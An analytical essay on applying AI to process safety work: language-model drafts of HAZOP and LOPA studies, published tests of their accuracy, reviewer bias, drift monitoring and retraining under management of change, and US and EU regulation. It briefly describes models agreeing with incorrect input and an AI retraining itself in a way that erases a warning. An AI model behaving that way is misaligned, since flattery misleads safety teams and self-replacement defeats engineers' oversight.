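Before a HAZOP team meets, someone has to collect the drawings, divide the plant into sections, find earlier studies and accident reports, and set up the worksheets. Jamieson's *AI’s Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* describes HAZOP.AI, an early language-model product for this work from his consultancy, Salus Technical. Users typed in a description of a section and received relevant accidents, questions for the meeting and a partly completed worksheet. They complained most about having to type the descriptions, but no software could then read piping drawings reliably at scale. The developers never fully stopped the model from proposing failures that were not credible.

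Drawings are less of an obstacle where plants store them as data. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026) represents a drawing as a network of connected equipment that a language model can search. Equinor's *Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation* describes a tool that simulates equipment failures on copies of a process model and puts the results into a draft worksheet. This gives the team simulated values, such as pressures, to check as well as plausible text. Equinor offers the draft as preparation for a chaired HAZOP team, not as an approval.

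Parham (2026), in *Safety System Complexity*, proposes checking a finished study with language models that cross-link a plant's records to reveal hidden combinations of failures. Parham works for a vendor, but the idea is reasonable. Such a model might detect that a relief valve calculation still uses the old feed rate after a later project raised it. An engineer could find this too, but only by reading both documents.

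Abdolhamidzadeh, in *The Role of AI in Modern Process Safety*, warns that AI tends to agree with incorrect input when it should challenge it. A team that asks a model whether its worksheet is complete may get a yes even if it isn't. The team would probably learn more by having the model list causes without seeing the worksheet, then comparing the two lists.

### What the tests found

In the most direct test, *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping and instrument drawing and the same prompt, then compared the results with a worksheet prepared by experts. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. HAZOP worksheets repeat a lot of vocabulary, so a draft can probably resemble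 a good one while connecting the wrong cause to a consequence.

Gemini wrote the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. If its share of valid scenarios fell within that range, a team would have had 7 to 13 usable ones per worksheet and more than 20 to discard. The models also suggested procedures as safeguards much more often than equipment, although LOPA gives little credit for a person following a procedure. Newer models have surpassed all four, so these results are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

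In *ChemE-as-Code*, Schweidtmann (2026) used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to design an ammonia plant on paper. The HAZOP cost about $12 in computing fees. In one row, a temperature control loop reads low and overheats the tubes of a furnace. The draft lists the loop's own high-temperature alarm but gives it no credit, because the alarm is part of the loop that failed. It recommends an independent trip instead. A LOPA needs this reasoning, but no HAZOP team has reviewed the study, so nobody knows how many other rows are wrong or missing. Ammonia production is also among the best-documented processes in the industry, which makes it a fairly easy case.

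Large language models can draft HAZOP worksheets quickly. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. To evaluate the drafts, they relied on experts' qualitative opinions because few industrial HAZOP studies are available for comparison.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test from the car industry, collected 3,000 cases in which certified engineers had analysed a car that accelerates or applies torque when it should not. It tested nine language models, including GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. A tenth model graded the written answers, and its grades closely matched engineers' grades on a sample of 180.

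Given a few worked examples, the models identified nearly all the people at risk. They did much worse at describing how the malfunction leads to the dangerous event, and no model scored above 0.2 out of 1 on this. They also assigned each case an integrity level, the car industry's equivalent of a SIL. The best result matched the engineers in 53 per cent of cases, whereas the two engineers who checked the data agreed with each other on about 90 per cent of entries.

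Asking the nine models to write out their reasoning first made one serious error more common. Together, they rated 41 per cent of safety-relevant cases as needing no integrity level, up from 15 per cent. They often misjudged whether the driver could keep control of the car. A LOPA team makes a similar judgement about whether an operator can respond to an alarm in time.

There is less evidence on FMEA. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites work in which language models produced many failure modes for FMEA tables, but reviewers often found them generic. FMEA should suit a model better than HAZOP in one respect, because the common failures of standard parts are well documented. Working out how each failure would affect a particular plant is harder.

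Nobody appears to have published a test of a language model on a complete LOPA. Justifying each frequency and showing that the layers are independent is harder than the arithmetic, which is unlikely to be the problem. When Abdolhamidzadeh asked OpenAI's o3 model how fast methane would escape through a one-inch hole in a pressurised vessel, its answer of 1.27 kilograms a second matched a hand calculation.

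The same difficulty arises with the safety requirements specification (SRS). *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared engineering documents written by language models with experts' versions. The wording was very similar, but the models fixed requirements too early, specified too much, and included unsupported estimates. A reader of the vessel's SRS would be unable to tell from the text whether a valve closing time had been measured or invented.

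### One HAZOP row for the vessel

Suppose a model drafts the high-pressure row from the vessel's drawings, data sheets and procedures. The pressure loop adjusts a valve on the gas outlet.

| Entry | What the model can draft | What the documents leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | More pressure | Nothing |
| First cause | The loop fails and closes the outlet valve | Nothing important |
| Second cause | None, since the drawing shows the valve under automatic control | The night shift leaves the valve in manual because the loop swings at low feed, so the valve stays put when the feed rises |
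| Consequence | The vessel exceeds its 22-bar design pressure and bursts, and the gas ignites | Contractors now take their breaks in a cabin beside it |
| Alarm | Sounds at 17 bar, from its own sensor | Since a repair, the alarm and the loop have shared one connection to the vessel |
| Operator | Closes the feed valve within 14 minutes | At night, the same operator also looks after tanker loading |
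| Other safeguards | SIF at 20 bar and a relief valve | A fitter sometimes shuts the hand valve under the relief valve and relies on memory to reopen it |

The entries in the middle column would save the team time and are easy to check. Those in the right-hand column usually come from an operator or fitter who hears the draft and objects to it.

Some of this knowledge is already in the plant's records, but nobody has looked for it. Control systems commonly log when a loop is in manual, so a model with access to that history could detect the night shift's habit. It might also identify a possible shared connection if both sensors always drifted together. But someone would still have to ask the operators why they leave the valve in manual, because the answer determines whether the plant should retune the loop or forbid the practice.

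### How an omission reaches the SIL

Suppose the feed rises sharply about 0.3 times a year while the valve is in manual. With the same alarm, relief valve and SIF as before, this cause adds 15 bursts in a million years to the 5 already on the LOPA sheet.

The shared connection is the more serious problem, because a blockage in it disables the loop's sensor and the alarm's sensor together. If blockages cause all the loop's failures and the SIF has its own connection, the alarm layer's PFD is 1 whenever the loop fails.

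| What the study missed | Bursts, in a million per year | PFD the SIF needs | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| The valve in manual | 20 | 0.025 | 1 |
| The shared connection | 50 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Both | 65 | 0.0077 | 2 |

The LOPA sheet would show 5 in a million in all four cases, below the target of 10. If staff knew about the valve, they could meet the target by testing the SIF every six months instead of every year. The shared connection would require a SIL 2 function or, much more cheaply, a new connection for the alarm. Even if plugging caused only one loop failure in five, the frequency would be 14 in a million, above the target.

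An invented safeguard, like a shared one, leads the team to count protection that does not exist. An invented cause mostly wastes money. A reviewer can strike out invented entries because they are on the page, but has no entry to check when a cause is missing.

### The case for automating the studies

Supporters of automation have good arguments against the traditional HAZOP study. *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* (Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur, 2024) describes it as slow, expensive, prone to bias and dependent on experts who are retiring. Of the 18 commercial tools the paper reviewed, ten were little more than templates and only two used AI. Kenexis' *Improving HAZOP Quality and Decreasing Time Using Large Language Models* adds that the travel involved puts most talented engineers off a career in safety.

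Another argument for using AI is that a team tired from days of meetings probably gives later sections less thought, while a model can apply every guideword to every section. The model's results may still vary, since Schweidtmann notes that two runs from the same instructions give different designs. A plant that wants consistency would have to run the model several times and compare the results.

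AI also makes a broad search for hazards cheap. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for hazards in an app that recommends hiking trails. It produced 1,159 in a few minutes for less than $2, and the researchers then used the model to help merge them into 50. A chemical plant would be harder to analyse, but the experiment shows how people's work shifts from listing hazards to deciding which ones matter.

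Traditional studies also leave room for improvement. Taylor (2025), in *Using Accident Anatomy Analysis and Small Language Models*, followed up risk analyses made over 36 years for 105 process plants. The plants had 82 major accidents, which killed 168 people. The analyses had predicted half of these accidents, which happened anyway. Missed hazards can therefore explain at most the other half. Preventing the predicted accidents required someone to act on the analyses. Automation could help with this if teams spent the time they saved on carrying out their recommendations.

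The best reason to automate these studies may be to revise them more often. Schweidtmann's system records which version of a drawing each HAZOP covers and marks the study for review if the drawing later changes. A plant could then redraft the affected rows after every modification, instead of possibly waiting years for the next full study.

Schweidtmann also tried a large modification, asking an AI agent to raise the ammonia plant's capacity by 20 per cent. The agent changed 128 of the 161 files that the increase should affect, in 49 minutes and for less than $9. The automated checks then found no errors, but the pipes and equipment were still sized for the old capacity, and in 36 pipes the flow was faster than the design allowed. The agent pointed this out in its report, but a manager who looked only at the error count would have missed it.

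### Who answers for the study, and who learns from it

A common objection to replacing the team is that a machine cannot be responsible. *Artificial Intelligence and Process Safety* proposes that professionals ask whether they would sign their name to the AI's analysis. Even if the analysis is as good as a team's, somebody has to understand it well enough to defend it, which limits the time saved. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of Liang and Sin's 200 rows, they would need almost 17 hours to check what the model wrote in 20 minutes.

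People also learn by taking part in the analysis. An operator who helped to analyse the vessel knows why the alarm is set at 17 bar and how little time remains after it sounds. Reading a finished worksheet probably teaches less, although nobody appears to have measured the difference. Schweidtmann has the same concern about junior engineers, who learn much of their judgement from routine checking that agents now do, and suggests having them challenge the AI's work instead. That might preserve much of the benefit for engineers, but operators would gain little unless they took part too.

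### The order of work, and shared blind spots

A reviewer who starts from an AI draft may search less widely for hazards than one who starts from a blank worksheet, an effect Siddique calls the "competence shadow". This happens because the draft suggests what kinds of hazard to consider, checking its entries takes up most of the reviewer's time, and reviewers doubt a hazard that the AI did not list. Managers may also shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes to produce.

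Siddique turns this into a formula. Let *h* be the share of hazards that a person finds alone, *a* the share that the AI finds, and *s* the fraction of a person's ability that survives when reviewing the AI's draft. The share found by an AI draft and one reviewer is

**a + (1 − a) × s × h**

With *h* at 0.85, *a* at 0.65 and *s* at about 0.1, this gives 0.68, which is worse than the person alone. Siddique compares several ways of working:

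| Way of working | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 85% |
| AI drafts, one person reviews | 68% |
| People analyse, AI only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| Three people and an AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| One person analyses first, then AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique chose the inputs as illustrations rather than measuring them, so the percentages are not a forecast for a real HAZOP. The AI also adds almost nothing to the 88 per cent, since the same formula gives 87.8 per cent for the three people without it and 87.9 per cent with it. The last row is the most useful result, because an AI draft cannot keep ideas off a list that a person wrote before seeing it.

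Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, uses a different precaution in its hazard identification tool. Engineers review a description of the system before the model proposes hazards. This should catch a misunderstanding of the plant early, but the engineers still see the hazards the AI proposes before listing their own.

A second AI can review the first one's work, with some benefit. In the ammonia project, separate sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the design and recorded 93 findings. One was that the design did not account for a burst tube in exchangers with a large pressure difference between their two sides. But Schweidtmann does not regard these reviewers as independent, because they use the same model as the designers.

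Suppose a model's first draft misses 10 of 100 hazards. An independent reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the omissions leaves 2. If the same model reviews the draft and cannot detect half of the omissions, it catches 4 of the other 5 at the same rate and leaves 6. A model from another company may share fewer blind spots, but both were probably trained on much the same published literature, and neither has first-hand knowledge of how the night shift runs the plant.

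Conventional software can catch some of what both models miss. Schweidtmann had a separate AI session insert 12 faults into the ammonia design without seeing the automated checks' rules. The checks identified four, including a trip that shared its transmitter with the control loop. For a relief valve set above its vessel's design pressure, they reported only that something had changed. They reported nothing when the AI changed a pressure let-down valve to fail open instead of closed, which is the kind of change an FMEA should examine.

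### Why fault detection cannot replace the study

Even a good fault-detecting AI does not reduce the need for hazard analysis, because it can only detect a fault once the plant is running, and only with the sensors that somebody decided to install. In a vessel's HAZOP before construction, the team can recommend a stronger vessel, a larger relief valve or a feed valve that closes when it loses air. After construction, each of these changes may require a shutdown and new equipment. A warning from the AI does not alter the equipment, and it may come too late for anyone to act.

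Developers also need a hazard study to build the detector. Amblard and colleagues, for example, trained theirs on simulated failures that someone first had to choose. A general anomaly detector doesn't need a list of failures, but it learns what is normal from operating data, which a new plant does not have. Normal data may also include a hazard. If the vessel's outlet valve has been in manual every night for years, the detector will treat that as ordinary operation.

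Fault detection can still improve a later study. If the AI detects a pressure rise that matches no cause on the worksheet, the team learns of the omission before it leads to an accident.

### What better models could change

Better models could remove many of the faults found in the published tests. They should produce fewer invalid scenarios, read drawings more accurately, grade risks more consistently and flag mistakes more readily. With access to operating history and maintenance records, they could also find much of what the documents leave out and prompt operators for the rest.

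A strong enough model would reverse Siddique's ranking. If the AI alone found 95 per cent of hazards, the formulas would give 95 per cent for an AI draft with one reviewer and 92 per cent for a person who worked first. The AI would have to find about 84 per cent for the original person to lose nothing by starting from its draft. Siddique gives 74 per cent, which does not satisfy the formula. The case for having people work first therefore depends on how good the AI is, and may weaken if AI improves.

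A better model would not remove the other objections. Someone must still be accountable for the study, however good it is, and operators would miss what they learn from taking part in the discussion. A model can ask about an unrecorded habit, but it depends on people answering honestly. Two copies of a better model would make fewer mistakes, but they would still tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

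It would also be hard to prove that a model finds 95 per cent of hazards, because nobody has a complete list for any real plant. Researchers could give models the original designs of plants that later had accidents and count how many of the causes the models identify. Published accidents may already be in their training data, so the test would need unpublished cases. Companies hold many of these but rarely release them.

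## What has to be checked again once the AI is running?

A hazard study describes the plant as it was when the team finished. The study of a pressure vessel can stay accurate for years because the vessel changes slowly, but an AI can change much faster. A plant may retrain it every few months, and a supplier may replace a hosted language model without anyone on site doing anything. The new version may behave differently from the one covered in the HAZOP, LOPA and tests.

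### Which change reopens which step

Plants control modifications through management of change. *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, 2008) treats any new software in a SIS as a modification. After some modifications engineers must return to the hazard analysis, and after others only to detailed design. The rule on new software doesn't cover an AI outside the SIS, but changes to the AI can still undermine the LOPA. For these changes too, it makes sense to identify the earliest analysis or design step whose result may no longer hold.

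| Change | What may no longer hold | Earliest step to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | The rate at which the AI causes upsets | The AI's HAZOP rows |
| New version from the supplier | The upset rate, and perhaps which inputs the AI uses | The AI's HAZOP rows, or its whole study if the supplier won't explain the changes |
| New prompt for an advisory language model | How often the advice is right | LOPA, for the alarm layer |
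| New tool for a language model | What the AI can reach | HAZOP, if the tool can write to the control system |
| Wider set-point range | The operator's 14 minutes | LOPA, then the limits in the SRS |
| New feedstock | Nearly everything, including the size of the relief valve | HAZOP of the unit |
| New sensor or data software | Units, resolution and delay of the AI's inputs | FMEA |

Prompts are the easiest of these to change without review, since anyone with access can reword one in a minute. The people who approve new sensors and feedstocks may not know that an AI depends on them, so the change form should include a question about this.

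The car industry has a stricter rule. Its document on AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800, requires any modified AI system to be re-approved before it returns to operation, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026).

### Changes that nobody requests

The process can also drift away from the conditions in which the AI was trained. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish two kinds of drift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but what the model learned about them still applies. A very hot summer might cause this kind of shift in the vessel. In a semantic shift, the learned rules stop working. For example, if the plant replaces the vessel's worn outlet valve with one that passes more gas at the same opening, every reading still looks normal, but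 the AI misjudges how the vessel will respond.

A check on the inputs would detect the hot summer but probably miss the new valve. To detect the valve's effect, engineers have to compare the AI's forecasts with actual results. Suppose its hourly forecasts of gas flow normally scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 4 per cent, and the valve makes them 2 per cent too low on average. A single forecast would not reveal this bias, but the average error of 64 independent forecasts has a standard error of only 0.5 per cent, so the bias would be clear in less than three days.

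Control loops can hide drift. If deposits slowly narrow the outlet, the pressure loop opens the valve further and keeps the pressure at its set point. The pressure trend looks normal until the valve is fully open, when the loop can no longer compensate for a rise in feed. Engineers should therefore track the valve opening as well. The plant should respond to this drift by cleaning the pipe rather than retraining the AI. Retraining would teach the AI to treat a half-blocked vessel as normal, so its forecast errors would disappear while the blockage remained.

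Forecasts are also unusually easy to check because the actual outcome is known soon afterwards, whereas a small leak that a leak camera misses may never be noticed.

A monitor that reports every unfamiliar input will produce many false alarms, and an unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong output. Flehmig and colleagues therefore add a second layer that shows the operator some of the AI's internal workings. Their framework is a concept derived from the literature, and they have not shown that operators can make good decisions with it.

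### Separate components for monitoring, supervising and updating

As described earlier, Flehmig proposed a human supervisor with separate monitoring and updating components for a model inside a SIF. The same arrangement could also serve an AI controller. In Myklebust and colleagues' version, the monitoring component combines its findings on outliers and drift into a degradation index. The supervisor then decides whether to keep using the AI, return to conventional control or have the AI retrained.

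This division suits drift, which usually leaves a person days or weeks to decide. It also prevents a model from replacing itself whenever its error score gets worse. In the case of the blocked outlet, such a replacement would have removed the warning. NTNU lists a faster version as a research question, namely how a simple conventional controller could detect unacceptable drift and take over by itself.

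*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies the design to ships that take on hydrogen fuel. The AI estimates a leak's size from the first ten seconds of sensor readings, then forecasts how the gas will spread. It only informs operators, and an independent shutdown system closes the valves if the gas becomes flammable. The paper adds an input guard to check the format, range and integrity of the data before the AI receives it.

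The model was trained on 32 tests, 22 physical experiments and 10 simulations. Its estimates of leak rate were off by 0.052 grams a second on average, but it severely underestimated leaks above 1 gram a second because it had few examples of them. The forecast would therefore be too optimistic for the largest leaks.

Flehmig and colleagues rely partly on the guard and the monitor to flag such cases, but they have built neither, and they left updating out of the study. A simple range check might not help, because the data include leaks of up to 1.27 grams a second and the model performs badly on a leak of 1.2, which is within that range. The second stage gives wider error margins for large leaks, but it works from the first stage's estimate, so the margins may be misleadingly narrow if that estimate is too low. The spread between the networks' leak estimates could still serve as a warning.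 Flehmig and colleagues conclude that the AI must remain advisory.

### One retraining, from request to return to service

Suppose the vessel's new outlet valve was installed during a shutdown as a like-for-like replacement, so nobody reviewed its effect on the AI. The monitor has now detected the bias in the forecasts, and the supervisor wants to retrain the AI.

1. **Request.** The engineer responsible for the AI asks to replace the model's learned parameters. The inputs, the set-point range and the feed limit stay the same. The request names the valve as the cause.
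2. **Impact review.** Lundteigen describes the purpose of this step as finding any reason not to make the change. The reviewers find one. All the new training data come from weeks of smooth running, so the model could lose what it had learned about upsets. They require the engineers to include the original simulated upsets, rerun with the new valve.
3. **HAZOP and FMEA.** The team revisits the AI's rows and the valve's. High pressure is no worse than before, but the larger valve can now empty the vessel faster, so the low-pressure row needs another look.
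4. **LOPA.** The sheet allows the AI 0.1 upsets a year. With 20 feed changes a year, that is one dangerous set point in 200 changes. The new model has to handle 598 independent simulated feed changes without a dangerous set point to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence. If it fails once, the total rises to about 950.
5. **Installation tests.** Engineers send the clamp a set point above its limit, cut the AI's connection, and force the run-time monitor to hand over to conventional control.
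6. **Trial.** For eight weeks the new model only proposes set points. The vessel will see about three feed changes in that time, which is enough to expose a gross error but not a rare one.
7. **Return to service.** Someone who did not train the model approves it. The plant records the version, the training data and the test results, and briefs every shift on how the behaviour has changed. The old model suits the old valve, so the plant must not keep it as the fallback.

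Relying on the old model's good record would save work, but Flehmig and colleagues regard it as an open question whether AI can use the "proven in use" route that functional safety standards offer for conventional software. As they describe it, this route requires documented conditions of use, a history of few dangerous failures, and an analysis showing that any differences in the new conditions introduce no dangerous systematic faults. That analysis is difficult for a retrained model, because nobody can list the differences by comparing the old and new parameters.

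A reasonable objection to all this work is that if every retraining takes three months, staff will put it off and the plant will run on an outdated model. One compromise would be to approve the test set and acceptance limits once, then let retrainings that change nothing else skip the full HAZOP review. This plant would still need the full review because it has also changed a valve.

### Comparing the plant with its assumptions

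SIL follow-up means checking, for as long as the plant runs, that the safety instrumented system still performs as its safety requirements specification and SIL require. Hauge and Lundteigen set a target for hidden failures by multiplying the number of devices by the time in service and the assumed failure rate. For example, 500 smoke detectors with an assumed rate of one failure per million hours each should produce about four failures a year. If staff find more, they should look for the cause and consider testing more often.

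The same calculation applies to upsets and demands. Suppose a site has 20 vessels like the one in the example, all with the same AI. The LOPA assumes that each vessel has 0.2 upsets a year, that the AI causes half of them, and that operators stop nine out of ten.

| Over two years, all 20 vessels | Assumed | Found | Chance of a count at least this high if the assumption is right |
|---|---|---|---|
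| Upsets | 8 | 10 | 28% |
| Upsets that reached a SIF | 0.8 | 4 | 1% |
| Hidden SIF failures found in tests | 4 | 5 | 37% |
| Hours in bypass | 800 | 3,600 | Not a matter of chance |

The number of upsets is close to the assumption, but the operators stopped only six out of ten, so the more likely problem is that they have come to rely on the AI to correct the pressure. At this rate each vessel would burst 50 times in a million years, five times the target. A manager who looked only at the four trips might conclude instead that the AI was causing too many upsets.

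Testing the SIFs every ten weeks would bring the calculated frequency back to the target, but with almost no margin, and operators would still miss four upsets in ten. Restoring the operators' response would be better. Lowering the alarm and the highest set point by 1 bar gives them five more minutes, and timed drills would show whether that is enough. Until then, the plant can go back to using the AI only for advice, or switch it off if operators respond no better that way.

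The increase in bypass hours needs its own explanation, because staff may be blocking trips so that pressure swings caused by the AI don't stop production. Each SIF is bypassed for an extra 70 hours a year, which adds about 0.008 to its PFD of 0.05 unless the substitute measures work.

Counting failures and demands takes some effort. Hauge and Lundteigen note that an automatic shutdown report normally records only whether each device operated, so someone has to go through it by hand. Myklebust and colleagues suggest using AI to help classify failures and demands. An engineer should still check any trip that the plant's AI may have caused, because wrongly logging it as a sensor fault would make the demand count too low.

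### What a functional safety assessment should ask

Independent assessors may return only every five years. An AI that the plant retrains every three months would be in about its twentieth version by then, so they need to examine a sample of past changes as well as the current model. They could ask:

- Is the model in service the one that the plant approved?
- Did every change go through review, including new prompts and supplier updates?
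- Which operating modes are missing from the training data, and what keeps the AI out of them?
- Do the counts of upsets, demands and bypass hours match the LOPA and the SRS?
- When did someone last force the run-time monitor to hand over, and did the conventional controller hold the process?
- Does any credited layer now depend on the AI, perhaps through a shared server or screen?
- Can every shift run the unit without it?

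A drill with the AI switched off is a better way to answer the last question than an interview. If nobody can answer the first question, the other evidence is much less useful because it may describe a different model.

### Predicted failures and longer test intervals

AI can also affect a SIF through maintenance. Proof tests cost money and often require a shutdown, so operators may want to test less often when an AI predicts equipment failures. If a SIF has two hidden dangerous failures per million hours, yearly tests give a PFD of 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.009, which is in SIL 2. Testing every two years doubles the PFD to about 0.018, and the function drops to SIL 1.

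A prediction offsets this loss only if it leads staff to repair a device before it fails, or very soon afterwards.

| Test interval | Share of hidden failures that the AI catches | PFD | SIL range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | None | 0.009 | 2 |
| Two years | None | 0.018 | 1 |
| Two years | 25% | 0.013 | 1 |
| Two years | 50% | 0.009 | 2 |

The AI must catch at least 43 per cent to keep the function in SIL 2, and half to match the yearly tests.

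The case for AI gets stronger once engineers admit that proof tests are imperfect. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021) gives a formula for a single device in which the test finds only a share C of the hidden failures, and the rest remain for the function's lifetime L:

**PFD = ½ × C × λ × T + ½ × (1 − C) × λ × L**

If yearly tests find 90 per cent of failures and the function has a lifetime of 20 years, its PFD is 0.025, rather than the 0.009 it would be if the tests found every failure. If an AI caught half of all failures, including half of those that the tests miss, the PFD would be 0.017 with tests every two years, so the function would be more reliable with less testing.

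Whether an AI can do this depends largely on the valve. In a worked example by Lundteigen and colleagues, with failure rates close to handbook values, the valve accounts for 73 per cent of a SIF's hidden failures and the pressure transmitter for 24 per cent. A transmitter produces data all the time, so a model can compare its readings with those of neighbouring instruments. A shutdown valve may stand open for a year without moving, which gives a model little data. An AI that caught every transmitter failure but no valve failures would not make up for a doubled test interval. Partial stroke testing, which moves the valve a short way at intervals, would provide some data and can reveal a stuck valve without AI. Lundteigen observes that plants increasingly use condition monitoring, but that it does not yet cover every type of failure.

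To measure the share of failures that the AI catches, the plant has to keep testing the devices every year, or it won't find the failures that the AI missed. Staff should log each prediction before the test and inspect every part they replace because of a warning, or false warnings will count as successes. Suppose the tests and inspections confirm 20 failures, of which the AI had predicted 14. If its real share were only 43 per cent, it would predict at least 14 about 1 per cent of the time. At two failures per million hours, 100 devices would take more than 11 years to produce 20 failures, so companies would probably have to pool their records.

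Plants can also judge the result by the failure rate alone. Hauge and Lundteigen would consider doubling a test interval if the observed rate is less than half the assumed rate and the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies below the assumed rate. For the SIF above, that takes about 131 device-years with no hidden failures, or about 359 with two. The assumed rate would have produced six failures in those 359 device-years. A plant with 100 devices would need about 16 months or just over three and a half years, respectively. Hauge and Lundteigen also want qualitative reasons for the change, and would return to the old interval if failures rose again. SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) updates their work and still includes methods for revising failure rates and test intervals.

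A longer test interval that depends on the AI is valid only while the AI keeps running and performs as well as before. If a new model version performs worse or the server fails for a month, the yearly interval applies again, and any valve that technicians last tested 18 months ago is already overdue.

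## What do the law and regulators require?

Most of the limits described so far come from standards and good engineering practice. IEC 61511 binds a company only where a law, permit or contract requires compliance. Major-hazard laws bind any plant that holds enough dangerous material. The main ones predate the use of trained models to run plant processes, so they don't name AI, but they still cover it.

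| Text | Force | Names AI? |
|---|---|---|
| US process safety management rule | Binding | No |
| EU Seveso III Directive | Binding through each country's law | No |
| EU AI Act | Binding, but its main duties for plants start in 2027 and 2028 | Yes |
| IEC 61511 | Voluntary in itself | No |
| Nine agencies' joint guidance | Voluntary | Yes |

### The American process safety rule

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the 1992 process safety management rule, 29 CFR 1910.119. It covers sites that hold listed chemicals above set quantities, or at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid in one place, with some exceptions. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, has the current wording under *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*.

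The employer must carry out a hazard analysis using HAZOP, FMEA, a fault tree, a checklist or an equivalent method. LOPA is not on the list, so the rule does not require a calculated accident frequency. But the analysis must cover human factors and what happens if engineering or administrative controls fail. An AI that adjusts the vessel's pressure is an engineering control, so the team must consider its failure. The team must also consider operators' reliance on the AI, which is a human factor.

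The rule also requires that a team with expertise in engineering and process operations do the analysis. The team must include an employee who knows that particular process and someone who knows the analysis method. A language model may draft the worksheet, but a plant that let it do the whole study would break the rule even if the result was good. A team that meets the same requirements must update and revalidate the analysis at least every five years.

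For an AI that the plant retrains often, the rule on management of change matters more. Before changing process technology, equipment or procedures, the plant must address:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes to operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who has to authorise it.

Affected staff need training before the changed process starts up. The only exemption is for a "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as one that satisfies the design specification. A new pressure transmitter of the same type would qualify, but a retrained model might not. If the model's specification lists only the inputs it reads and the range of values it may write, a new version could meet it and still behave differently when the feed changes. A plant might argue that passing an agreed set of tests is part of the specification. The rule doesn't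 make clear whether that would be enough, so it is safer to treat retraining as a change.

Several other clauses also apply to an AI. The plant must document the safe upper and lower limits of the process, and a modification that changes this information requires a safety review before start-up. The plant must also regularly inspect and test controls, alarms and interlocks, and keep records that identify each item. For an AI, the record should presumably include the model version. Operating procedures must assign responsibility for emergency shutdown to qualified operators, so an AI may recommend or trigger a shutdown but cannot take over that responsibility.

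Finally, the employer must document that equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". This requirement gives voluntary standards some legal weight. In 2000 OSHA accepted ISA S84, the American forerunner of IEC 61511, as one such practice. A plant may follow a different practice, but it must be able to defend the choice.

### Europe's major-accident rules

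The Seveso III Directive of 2012 applies to sites with dangerous substances above set quantities and puts those with the largest quantities in an upper tier. Every operator must take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and be able to prove this to the authorities. Each operator must also have a written accident prevention policy and a way of putting it into practice, including procedures for planning modifications.

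Operators of upper-tier sites must also submit a safety report showing that they have identified their major-accident scenarios and made their equipment and operation safe and reliable enough. They must review the report at least every five years, and earlier if new facts or technical knowledge justify it. They must also review it, and update it where necessary, before making any modification that could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards.

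Suppose the vessel's safety report assumes one upset every ten years and an operator who responds nine times out of ten. An AI that raised the upset rate to one every two years would undermine what the company had told the authority, even if the vessel itself had not changed. The company would first judge whether the change was "significant", and inspectors could disagree.

The directive is less specific than the American rule about how to analyze hazards. It prescribes no method and does not require a team like the one OSHA requires, so a study done mainly by AI would not automatically breach it. The operator would still have to defend the study to an inspector.

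### When an AI is a "safety component"

For "high-risk" AI, the EU AI Act adds duties such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and adequate accuracy. Most of these fall on the provider, which is usually the supplier but may be the plant if it develops its own AI. AI in a process plant can become high-risk by two routes, and both normally require it to be a safety component.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI intended solely to assist users, optimise performance or automate a task has no safety function, but it can still qualify if its failure endangers people or property.

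The first route covers AI in products already subject to certain EU product laws, including those on pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. It applies only if the product also needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. Manufacturers may assess only the lowest-risk category of pressure equipment themselves, so a large vessel of flammable gas would meet this condition.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give two examples that closely fit process plants. In one, an AI predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown. In the other, an AI monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown. The leak camera in the earlier example resembles the second. Keeping it out of the LOPA would avoid a SIL claim but would not change its intended purpose. Under the draft, that purpose depends partly on the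 supplier's sales material, so a supplier that advertises its AI as preventing accidents may bring it within the definition.

It is less clear whether optimisers are safety components. The draft's example is an AI that improves combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is efficiency, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. The AI that adjusts the vessel's set point might qualify for the same reason. Its supplier could argue that the SIF and the relief valve stop its errors from endangering anyone. A regulator could reply that the European Commission describes endangerment as an increase in hazard, and that the AI in the earlier calculation made bursts five times as frequent. The draft sets no numerical threshold.

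It is also uncertain whether such an AI is part of a product. The draft covers add-ons and remote services, but a safety component must be part of a regulated product or intended to become part of one. An AI sold with a packaged gas-compression unit fits that description better than one that a refinery connects to its control system years later to run a whole distillation unit.

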